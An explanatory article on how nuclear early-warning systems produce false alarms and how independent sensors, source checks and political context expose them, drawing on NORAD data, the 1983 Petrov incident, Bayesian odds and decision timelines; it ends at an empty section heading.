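# How independent sensors, source checks and political context catch false alarms of nuclear attack

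## What is a strategic warning system, and what counts as a false alarm?

A strategic warning system is the chain of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that detects a nuclear attack and reports it to a country's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built large ones during the Cold War because each feared that the other might destroy its bombers and missiles on the ground. The United States and Russia still run them. A land-based missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a submarine off the coast can arrive in about ten, so the people who run the system have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. Sometimes the system has given them a false alarm, which is a report of an attack when there is none.

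In some US military documents, "strategic warning" has the narrower meaning of notice, probably from intelligence sources, that an enemy may be about to start hostilities. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, use it in the wider sense, which includes the systems that detect missiles already in flight.

### Sensors, links and command posts

The best public description of the US warning system is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms. It divides the system into sensors, the computers and links that process and carry their data, and the command posts where officers decide what the data mean.

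The two main types of sensor are satellites and ground radars. Satellites carry infrared detectors that pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor, so they can register a launch almost at once, anywhere in their view. They lose most of that signal when the main engines burn out, several hundred seconds into the flight. Ground radars bounce radio waves off the object to measure its position and speed, and a computer uses these to work out where it came from and where it will land. A radar can't detect a missile until it climbs into the radar's field of view, so its report usually comes some minutes after the satellite's. The United States has such radars in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. Some satellites also carry detectors for nuclear explosions, which can confirm that a weapon has gone off.

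Ground stations turn the raw signals into messages and send them on, often over a fast ordinary line and a slower, more robust one at the same time. The most important recipient is NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace command in Colorado, whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. In 1980 the other three main command posts were the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three.

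### From detection to notification

US Strategic Command set out how a signal travels through this network in a 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law, and its director, Hayes (2026), examined the text in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction defines three warning roles.

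Detection means distinguishing an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Computers compare each infrared signature with those of earlier launches, and if something harmless looks enough like a missile, the sensor or its operator may send a notification. Discrimination means separating threatening events from the rest by features such as location and direction of flight. A real missile can pose no threat, as when a country fires one at its own test range. Notification means sending the results to the command centres, by computer or by voice, with the who, what, when and where needed for a decision.

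*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives rough times for these steps. A "quick look" report flags a possible launch within 30 seconds. The launch point and direction follow over the next minute and a half, and about 30 seconds later the system labels the event a threat or no threat. Meanwhile, NORAD's staff telephone the sensor site, check the object against a catalogue of those already in orbit, and ask about solar activity and any relevant intelligence.

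Detection, discrimination and notification can each fail while the others work. Detection went wrong in October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a submarine-launched missile that was actually a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit (National Security Archive, *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*). Discrimination went wrong in March 1980. The sensors correctly detected four missiles that a Soviet crew had fired from the Kuril Islands in training, but the "fan" of one track, the area it seemed to threaten, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as a White House military aide told his superior the next morning (Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). Notification went wrong three months later, when a faulty chip in NORAD's message equipment caused it to send other command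 posts reports of missiles that no sensor had detected.

According to SI 534-16, operators can adjust the balance between a role's performance and the number of anomalous reports it generates, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

### Two errors that pull against each other

The opposite of a false alarm is a missed attack. SI 534-16 has blunt names for the pair at the level of the individual operator: releasing a report of a missile event that did not occur is a "false report", and failing to release a real one is a "mission failure". Marsh applied the same distinction to the decision that follows. Either the country is under attack and does not fire back, or it fires back at an attack that never happened. (She calls the missed attack the Type I error; most statisticians would give that label to the false alarm.)

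Raising a sensor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real launches, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sensor gives every event a score. Harmless events average 0 and real launches average 4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the operators set the alarm to sound above 2, it will sound for 2.3% of harmless events and miss 2.3% of real launches. If they raise the threshold to 3, it will sound for only 0.13% of harmless events but miss 16% of real launches. The operators have accepted more missed launches in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the sensor is no better at distinguishing launches from harmless events.

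With a fixed body of evidence, lowering the probability of one error raises that of the other. Marsh states this as a general rule, but better evidence can lower both. If a better sensor, or a second one, moves the average score of a real launch from 4 to 6, a threshold of 3 brings both error rates down to 0.13%.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and the US military sets different thresholds for different missiles. Short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, or theatre, arrive so quickly that commanders there have adopted "assured" warning, as it is termed in SI 534-16. They want the fastest possible report and accept that more of the reports will be false. Soldiers lose little by taking shelter from a missile that never comes. Strategic warning goes to the president and bears on the use of nuclear weapons. The instruction requires this information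 to be accurate and "unambiguous" as well as timely. Hayes doubts that real sensor data can often meet that standard, and thinks it is misleading to base procedures on the assumption that they will.

Strategic and theatre warning have different standards, but both rely on the same infrared satellites and the same control station in Colorado, so a fault in this equipment could affect both at once. In peacetime, a theatre warning operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one.

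### Three conferences and a disputed count

During the Cold War, US officers assessed ambiguous warnings in a series of telephone conferences, each involving more senior people. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers of the four command posts, any of whom could call it. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the forces began to take protective measures such as readying aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no case of the United States holding one.

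NORAD gave Marsh the number of conferences for seven years:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, who modelled the risk of accidental war in 1984, counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which makes 255 in 1983, or about five a week. Two years later, in *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data and concluded that, if the superpowers were ready to fire on warning alone, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. Large counts of this kind still circulate.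 A Spanish-language paper, *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), gives 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack for 1977 to 1984. The possible-threat column above adds up to 999 for 1977 to 1983, so the figure looks like the same column with one more year added.

Marsh objected that a conference is not an alarm. She adopted NORAD's definition of a false alarm as a display of missiles heading for defended territory, with impact points there, when the attack is not real. Most conferences did not meet that definition. They were the normal response to a foreign launch, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* also described them in 1985. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the Soviet Union conducted about 50 to 60 test launches a year and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the tracks pointed somewhere harmless (Brown (1980),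 in *False Missile Alerts*). Marsh attributed the steep rise in the number of conferences to new, more sensitive sensors that operators had to calibrate, more Soviet testing, and a change in the rules for calling a conference.

She is right about the definition, but her explanations do not cover every case. Even if every one of Brown's test launches had led to a conference on a possible threat, about 90 of the 149 such conferences in 1980 would need another cause. Conferences over repositioned or reconfigured sensors are not among them, because NORAD counted those as routine. Natural events that resembled a missile must have caused some of the rest, and these are false detections even if nobody reported an attack.

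The number of threat assessment conferences isn't a reliable count of false alarms either. Marsh treats all six as false alarms and writes that in each case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater list the causes of the four held in 1979 and 1980, and two of these contradict her, because the radar at Mount Hebo did report a launch and the missiles from the Kuril Islands were real. The list also leaves out an alarm on 6 June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines, because it never led to a threat assessment conference.

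Barrett and colleagues let the answer depend on the political situation. In calm periods, their risk model treats only the more senior conferences as serious indications of attack. In a crisis, it also counts a display conference that officers have not yet resolved, because NORAD might then read missing or unclear sensor data as a sign of attack. This seems a better guide to danger than either extreme, since the same ambiguous signal can matter far more in a crisis than in a calm period. But if the question is only how often the system falsely reported an attack to national command posts, the evidence points to a few times a year at most in the late 1970s, far fewer than 255.

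Hayes notes that the United States has released no comparable figures for recent years, although wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have sometimes put hundreds of missiles a day in view of the same satellites. There has never been a count for the Soviet Union or Russia. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, describes the documentary evidence as virtually nonexistent and relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He thinks these give fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents are known.

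### Launch on warning

The possible consequences of a false alarm depend on what a government is prepared to do before the first warhead lands. A bomber can turn back after takeoff, but a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The argument for it is that missiles in known silos may not survive if their owner waits. Both the United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 Union of Concerned Scientists publication.

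Writers define "launch on warning" differently. Marsh used it for a launch based on a warning from one type of sensor, and used "launch under attack" for a launch based on warnings from two types. Both happen before impact, so both are launch on warning in the broader sense. She calculated that if NORAD waited for the second type of sensor, a president would have between 14 and 21 minutes to decide if the missiles came from the Soviet Union, and between zero and three minutes if they came from a submarine.

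Three safeguards can expose a false alarm within that time. A provenance check traces a warning back to the sensor, message or document that produced it, and tests whether it is real, current and unaltered. Corroboration means confirming the warning with a second source whose errors are independent of the first's, as in the US practice of dual phenomenology, which pairs infrared satellites with radar. Context is what officials know apart from the sensor reading, such as relations with the supposed attacker, launches other countries have announced, and what a real attack would look like.

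## Why can one stream of data not settle whether an attack has begun?

Even when a good sensor raises an alarm, an attack can still be very unlikely, because nuclear attacks are much rarer than sensor errors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of this effect.

### Bayes' rule and the rarity of attacks

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 5, for instance, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds express how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the probability of an alarm if there is none. Multiplying them gives the new odds:

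odds of an attack after the alarm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an attack starting in any given ten-minute window is 1 in 100 million, and that a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm a year. A year contains about 52,600 windows, so the probability of a false alarm in each is about 1.9 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.000019, or about 52,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 in 100 million gives odds of about 0.00052, so the chance that an attack is under way after an alarm is about 1 in 1,900.

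With these numbers, an attack starts about once in 1,900 years, and the satellites give about 1,900 false alarms in that time. An officer who knows only that an alarm has sounded cannot tell whether it is the real one.

The alarm is still strong evidence, because it raises the probability of an attack 52,000-fold, to 1 in 1,900. That chance deserves an officer's full attention, but it is a very poor reason to fire missiles.

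Improving the sensor helps less than one might expect. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them hardly changes the chance that an alarm is real. Reducing false alarms from one a year to one in ten years raises that chance to about 1 in 190. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could give only one false alarm in about 1,900 years. Nobody could verify that it was so reliable, because showing this with 95% confidence would require running the system for about 5,700 years without a false alarm.

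The prior probability is the least certain number in the calculation. There is no record of nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate it, and political context can change it greatly.

### What a classifier's confidence measures

A single-stream model is a program that uses one kind of input, such as infrared satellite data, to assess whether an attack is under way. These programs often attach a confidence score to their result. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (September 2026), for example, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI tools that would produce "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. A score of 99.9% usually doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance of attack.

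A classifier's score estimates, at best, how often a signal like the present one came from a launch among the labelled examples it was trained on. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of launches and harmless events, because a program trained on one launch per million harmless events can be right almost every time by never reporting a launch. Equal numbers amount to prior odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of 52,000 from the example then gives a confidence of 99.998%, whereas with the prior odds of a real attack it gives a probability of 1 in 1,900.

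Engineers can correct for this by dividing out the odds in the training data and multiplying by realistic ones, but this works only if the events the program meets in service resemble those it learned from. No country has ever suffered a mass nuclear missile attack, so developers must rely on data from test launches, space launches, missiles in regional wars and simulations. A simulated attack contains only what its programmers thought of. In a study of past nuclear near misses, the British policy institute Chatham House similarly argues that programmers can build in some factors, such as the number of incoming missiles, but can't foresee every outcome, and that a system trained in one environment may not work in another.

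Records of harmless events are plentiful, but the dangerous event may be of a kind that nobody has recorded yet. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that systems built on hand-written rules often perform poorly in novel situations. With neural networks, an adversary can craft false data that they misidentify with high confidence. A high confidence score therefore does not guarantee that the program's training data included anything like the current event.

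### The alarm of 26 September 1983

An unfamiliar natural event set off the best-known Soviet false alarm. The alarm came from Oko (Russian for "eye"), a group of nine satellites that watched for launches from missile fields in the United States. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) used orbital mechanics and public information to work out how Oko operated.

Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that carried it to about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there it viewed the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile soon stood out against black space, while sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of it. Forden and his co-authors believe that the detectors also had a filter for infrared wavelengths that hot exhaust emits strongly and cold air absorbs. The air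 also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, so the designers accepted later detection in return for fewer false alarms.

The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field for land-based missiles, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, high clouds above Malmstrom reflected sunlight directly at the detector. The clouds were so high that there was little air in the way to absorb the light. The designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to suppress reflections, but it made this one stronger. As different clouds came into line, the computer registered five launches, one after another.

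The three authors acknowledge that the clouds over Malmstrom are partly a guess. The broader explanation, that sunlight reflected from clouds caused the alarm, has better support. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night, told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that a six-month investigation had reached that conclusion. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, using a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator. One would expect this if its engineers blamed the sun. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, a computer program that should have filtered out such reflections failed to do so. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the alignment may have been the first since the system became operational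 a year earlier. If so, the programmers had no earlier case to learn from.

Petrov was the lieutenant colonel in command of Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' data. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a red screen showed "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system reported a second launch a minute later, then three more, and that the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". According to Chatham House, the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating, shown on the console as a 3.

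To earn that rating, the signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks. The checks probably all used the same satellite's data. If so, they were not independent evidence, and a reflection that looked enough like a rocket could pass every one. Petrov said the strength of the result made him suspicious, because he doubted that a target could pass all the checks under those conditions.

Chatham House also writes that readings from other Oko satellites matched those from the first. This is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, because a satellite in a different position should not have caught the same reflection.

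### What Petrov said of his reasons

Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false. He did so within about a minute according to General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defences, and in less than five according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview he gave the *Washington Post* reporter David Hoffman. He gave different reasons at different times:

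- To Hoffman, in the 1990s, he spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut" and said he knew the system had flaws. He also said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.
- In 2013 he told the BBC about the suspiciously clear alert, and about a group of support operators who had registered no missiles. His instructions were to rely on the computer instead.
- In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, he pointed to the lack of confirmation from ground radar. He said he'd had no time to think about whether he might start a world war.
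- The same year, he told Shuster that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting one.

The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Russian research institute, treats such changes as signs of embellishment. It notes that Petrov said in some interviews that his superiors had forbidden him to use the operators' information, and in others that this information helped him decide. Both can be true, because an officer may be influenced by something he isn't supposed to consider. A man who decided within minutes, under a siren, also probably couldn't say later exactly which reason had moved him. But we can't tell from the interviews which reason mattered most.

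Petrov's reasons also differed in how strong they were as evidence. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of an attack and the radars perhaps 15. In the first few minutes the radars would have detected nothing even if the missiles had been real, so the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence until later. Petrov told the BBC that he felt relief after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

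The small number of missiles was better evidence of a false alarm. Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, so five launches looked more like a fault than like that kind of attack. But the low number was luck, and Forden warns that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of launch reports, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

Petrov also had reason to distrust the equipment. He had helped to install it and, according to Chatham House, had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Twelve Oko satellites had already failed. A faulty system gives more false alarms, which lowers the likelihood ratio of any alarm it gives.

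In several interviews, Petrov put the chance that the attack was real at 50-50. With the sensor in the earlier example, an alarm would justify those odds only if one already expected about one nuclear attack a year, and a less reliable sensor would require expecting even more. That rate seems far too high, even for September 1983, a tense month in which Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Petrov probably meant that he did not know, but his figure suggests how strongly an alarm with a top reliability rating can affect a trained engineer who doubts it.

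### Did his report alone decide between peace and war?

Petrov passed the alarm on to army headquarters, with his judgment that it was false. In the popular version, Soviet rules called for a nuclear counterattack, and he prevented one by keeping the alarm to himself. The BBC article opens with this version but later describes his call to headquarters to report a malfunction.

Petrov's superiors may already have known about the alert. Peace Magazine reports that it had gone automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues consider this possible because Petrov's later account suggests that officers there were calling him for information. But according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list of incidents, the satellite data reached the warning system's command post, which sent no false warning to the authorities above it.

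Petrov also could not launch anything. His centre reported to the main warning centre. According to the PIR Center, the main centre compared satellite alarms with data from other sensors before it informed the supreme commander and the defence minister. Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, told the PIR Center that Serpukhov-15 never had a "red button", and that Oko was still in trial operation and outside the system for controlling the forces. Another retired general, Vladimir Dvorkin, said in the Los Angeles Times interview that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation in any case. RFE/RL reports that in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons based on data from a single source.

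Russian officials have an interest in presenting their system as safe, so their assurances deserve some caution. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counterintelligence at the KGB, saw a danger that Soviet leaders, who feared a surprise attack, would decide to strike first. But the officials' account fits what outside researchers believe about Soviet planning. Chatham House writes that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack rather than on warning, meaning that missiles would leave once an attack had begun to land. Marsh uses "launch under attack" more broadly. A confirmed alarm might have led to a preliminary command, which readied the chain of command to pass on a launch order but did not fire any missiles.

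The satellite system falsely reported five launches with its highest reliability rating, and an officer who was unsure told his superiors that the report was wrong. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had told them it was right, so the evidence does not establish that he was "the man who saved the world". Several more people would have had to make the same mistake before a missile left its silo, but an expert would already have confirmed the report to them, and the political leadership was frightened.

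### What better classifiers can fix

There is a strong case for improving single-sensor software, because it already removes many errors. The detectors on the American Defense Support Program satellites, for example, scan the Earth every ten seconds, and each records light from patches about a kilometre across. Forden and colleagues explain that onboard electronics subtract the slowly changing background and send down only signals above a threshold. Computers then compare each signal with the previous and next scans, because a missile will usually have moved into another patch between scans, while most natural sources will have hardly moved.

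Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that US Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. A team led by Anita McCorvey, a Space Force official, proposed a machine learning program that would assess dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, and remove false tracks before operators saw them. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and none of the real ones. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman developed the algorithms for operational use from 2025.

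Operators would then have about 240 false tracks to examine for each real one instead of 1,200, leaving more time for difficult cases. Software might also catch some equipment faults. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction. A modern classifier would quite possibly have dismissed the reflection of 1983, because the positions of the sun and the satellites are known in advance. Soviet and Russian engineers have since changed both hardware and software to filter out such events.

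However, the trial may have included few real tracks. If its tracks had the same mix as the Space Force's normal workload, only about 80 were real. A program that loses none of 80 real tracks could still have a true loss rate of up to about 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The developers may have included a larger share of real tracks, which would make the result stronger, but no real track can have come from a mass nuclear attack.

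Most false tracks never reach national leaders as alarms, so cutting tracks by 80% may not cut alarms by 80%. Even if it did, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from about 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 380 in the earlier example.

If a reflection and a rocket produce the same readings in a detector, no program that relies on those readings alone can tell them apart. Switching to a different single sensor only changes which natural events cause false alarms. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* records that radio noise from the sun set off warnings at a radar site near Riga in April 1980, and at two others in December 1982.

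Other errors arise after the sensor has collected its data. A perfect classifier of satellite data would not have stopped the false reports that a faulty NORAD chip produced in June 1980. Officers also could not have learned from a perfect launch detector that the missiles from the Kuril Islands were only an exercise.

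## How does a second, independent sensor expose a false alarm?

Even if a sunlit cloud and a rocket look the same to an infrared detector, an instrument that measures something other than heat can still distinguish them. The United States uses ground radar for this. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, NORAD's commander reports an attack with high confidence only after infrared satellites and radars have both detected it. Hart and Goldwater called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system. This check works as long as the two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons, which they mostly do.

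### What sets off each sensor

According to Forden and colleagues, the American Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites suppressed reflected sunlight by measuring infrared light at wavelengths that air absorbs strongly, around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. This delayed rocket detection by about a minute.

Other sources that are hot or bright enough at those wavelengths can still get through. DSP satellites, the last two of which went out of service in September 2026, picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* adds fires at oil and gas facilities, some of which are in the same part of the northern United States as the missile fields.

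None of these looks like a missile on radar. The big American warning radars use wavelengths of tens of centimetres. Cloud droplets are far too small to return much of an echo at those wavelengths, and sunlight on a cloud produces no echo. A burning gas plant thousands of kilometres away is below the radar's horizon. To resemble an incoming warhead, an object has to be solid, high above the Earth and moving at several kilometres a second on a path that ends at a target.

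Space contains many solid, fast objects. NORAD was already tracking more than 4,000 when Marsh wrote in 1985. In October 1979, a falling rocket body caused the false launch report at Mount Hebo. Its motor had burned out long before, so an infrared satellite would have recorded no launch where the radar placed one. Radio noise from the sun, which set off Soviet radars in 1980 and 1982, doesn't produce a rocket's heat signature either.

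Officers can also compare the sensors' reports in detail. A satellite report gives the time, place and rough direction of a launch, which an officer can use to work out where a radar should detect the missile a few minutes later. A radar echo in the wrong part of the sky does not confirm the alarm.

### Two infrared satellites are still one phenomenology

A second infrared satellite also helps, though more narrowly. Two satellites that view an exhaust plume from different directions can fix its position in three dimensions, which US officers call stereo coverage. Forden argued in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), a blog post about the newer Space-Based Infrared System, that a second view may be even more important for eliminating false alarms. When the sun, a cloud and one satellite line up, as they apparently did in 1983, a satellite elsewhere doesn't receive the glare.

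Forden's example was an image taken by one of the new satellites during a rocket launch from California in November 2006. Clouds near the edge of the Earth were far brighter than in a similar image taken at noon on another day, because the sun, Earth and satellite had almost lined up. Forden thought the satellite might report a series of launches if a storm front crossed that edge and the sun lit one thundercloud after another. The Soviet Union's later geostationary satellite gave it a second view of this kind.

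Stereo should also expose many fires, since it shows that the heat stays on the ground. But both satellites measure the same thing with similar detectors, and neither can easily follow a missile after its engines stop. If their software misclassifies some new kind of hot, rising object as an attack, a second view may repeat the error. SI 534-16, the 2011 US instruction on missile warning, treats stereo and dual phenomenology separately. Hayes explains that, for theatre warning, a region gets the top rating only if the satellites cover all of it in stereo. The rating for strategic warning combines infrared and radar.

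### How much a second alarm adds

In the earlier example, a satellite alarm left the chance of an attack at about 1 in 1,900, or odds of 0.00052. Now add a radar with the same error rates as the satellites, 99% detection and one false alarm a year, and suppose that its errors are independent of theirs. If it also reports an attack in the same ten-minute window, Bayes' rule applies again, and the odds after the satellite alarm become the new prior odds:

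0.00052 × 52,000 ≈ 27

Odds of 27 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 96%. Comparing how often each event happens gives the same answer. Both systems would give a false alarm in the same window about once in 52,600 years, while in this example a real attack begins about once in 1,900 years.

If the radar should have detected the missiles but shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls about a hundredfold, to 1 in 190,000, because the radar misses only 1% of real attacks.

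Adding a second, independent sensor costs much less than perfecting the satellites. Two such sensors that each give a false alarm once a year will both give one at the same time less often than a single sensor that gives a false alarm once in 1,900 years.

The result still depends on the prior probability. If attacks were a hundred times rarer than the example assumes, alarms from both sensors would raise the chance of an attack to only about 21%. But the calculation counts any two alarms in the same ten minutes as a match, even if they indicate different origins for the missiles. If only one in ten coincidental pairs of false alarms agreed well enough to count, a matching pair would raise the odds in favor of an attack to about 270 to 1, using the example's original prior.

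Marsh made a similar estimate, assuming that all the sensors together gave one false alarm a year, at random times. She calculated how often two alarms would overlap for at least three minutes, the minimum time the United States would need to fire its missiles. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so this should happen about once in 19,500 years. For a submarine's missile with a 12-minute flight, the alarms would have to come within nine minutes of each other, which should happen once in 58,400 years. If a president were willing to fire on a warning from only one kind of sensor, a false alarm that might lead to war would occur about once a year.

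She considered 19,500 years a minimum, because it includes pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor. But the frequency of chance pairs rises with the square of the false alarm rate, so ten false alarms a year would produce a pair about every 195 years.

Her estimate, like the example above, also assumes that no single fault or event can mislead both sensors. If one can, double alarms could be far more common. Barrett points out that the rule can't screen out false messages that arise outside the sensors, as in the NORAD chip failure of 1980, or real launches that look like an attack in both satellite and radar data.

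### High confidence, low confidence and coverage

During the Cold War, NORAD's commander told the president whether his confidence in a warning was low or high. According to Marsh, the commander could report at least low confidence if the sensor site's own display agreed with NORAD's. He reported high confidence when a second type of sensor had detected the same launch.

Her thesis is inconsistent about what happened in between. In one passage, the commander calls a missile attack conference only after he has reached high confidence. In her timelines, he may call it with either grade of confidence, and the president may then have to decide on infrared data alone. She expected any president to be reluctant to retaliate on a low-confidence report, but the rule of dual phenomenology did not forbid it. The rule determined what NORAD could tell the president, who still decided whether to fire.

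Even when a second sensor confirms a launch, an officer might not know how large the attack is. If a satellite and a radar place one launch in slightly different spots, the display may show two launches, and debris can make four or five missiles look like 30.

SI 534-16 keeps the requirement for two kinds of sensor and adds a way to rate whether they are in a position to meet it. According to Hayes, the instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to detect land-based and submarine-launched missiles by dual phenomenology. The managers of the infrared and radar systems each rate how much of a defined threat area their system covers:

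| Rating | Share of the threat area covered |
|---|---|
| Green | 75% or more |
| Yellow | 25% to 74.9% |
| Red | Less than 25% |

Officers can use the rating to interpret a missing second detection. A system can be rated green even if it leaves a quarter of the area unwatched, and this gap matters mainly when the radar doesn't report an attack. Suppose the radar in the example covers 75% of the area, and an attack is equally likely to come through any part of it. Alarms from both sensors still make an attack about 95% likely. But if the satellites report an attack and the radar doesn't, the chance falls only from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 7,500, because real missiles could have come through the gap. Operators who know the launch point can interpret the radar's silence more accurately by checking whether the missiles' path should cross the part that the radar covers.

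The instruction dates from 2011, and newer rules may have replaced it. The U.S. Space Force (2022) kept the same general standard in a directive that requires its warning units to supply "unambiguous, timely" data for the threat assessments that NORAD gives the president.

### How long confirmation takes

A second detection is useful only if it comes before the president has to decide. Marsh broke the time between launch and impact into steps:

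1. The satellites' first full report arrives by about two minutes after launch.
2. The system takes 30 seconds to label the event a threat or no threat.
3. A radar detects the missile three to seven minutes later, depending on its path and which radar is in position.
4. NORAD's commander needs about 30 seconds to state high or low confidence.
5. Firing American missiles takes at least three minutes, for encoding the order, decoding it, checking that it is genuine and unlocking the weapons.

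She thought six minutes more realistic for the last step, to allow for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial". With a flight of 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 12 for one fired from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore, these intervals leave the following times:

| Minutes left | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Before impact, after the satellites' report | 28 | 10 |
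| Before impact, after the threat label | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Before impact, after the radar detection | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Before impact, after the commander's assessment | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| For the president, if firing takes 3 minutes | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| For the president, if firing takes 6 minutes | 14 to 18 | 0 |

Marsh's summary table gives higher figures for land-based missiles after the radar detection and after the assessment. These figures do not fit her intervals, though her figures for the president's time do.

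For a land-based missile, waiting for the radar leaves the president only slightly less time. Using a timeline that includes the telephone conferences, Marsh calculated that a president who acted on the satellites alone would have 20.5 minutes, and one who waited for the slowest radar detection would have 17.5. The three-minute wait is worthwhile because radar confirmation raises the chance that the attack is real from 1 in 1,900 to 96%.

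Waiting for radar to detect a submarine's missile can use up all the time available for a decision. A depressed trajectory keeps the missile low, which delays detection. A launch from about 500 miles offshore, which Marsh took to be roughly the closest practical distance, both shortens the flight and delays detection, leaving no time to decide.

Her submarine figures may be a little too pessimistic. Elsewhere in the thesis she says Pave Paws, the radar that watches the coasts, detects submarine-launched missiles two to five minutes after launch, but her timeline implies 5.5 to 9.5 minutes. With the earlier detection times, the president would have about 3.5 to 6 minutes on a 12-minute flight, if firing took three minutes. That is still very little time to learn of an attack, hear the evidence and choose a response.

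### What newer sensors change

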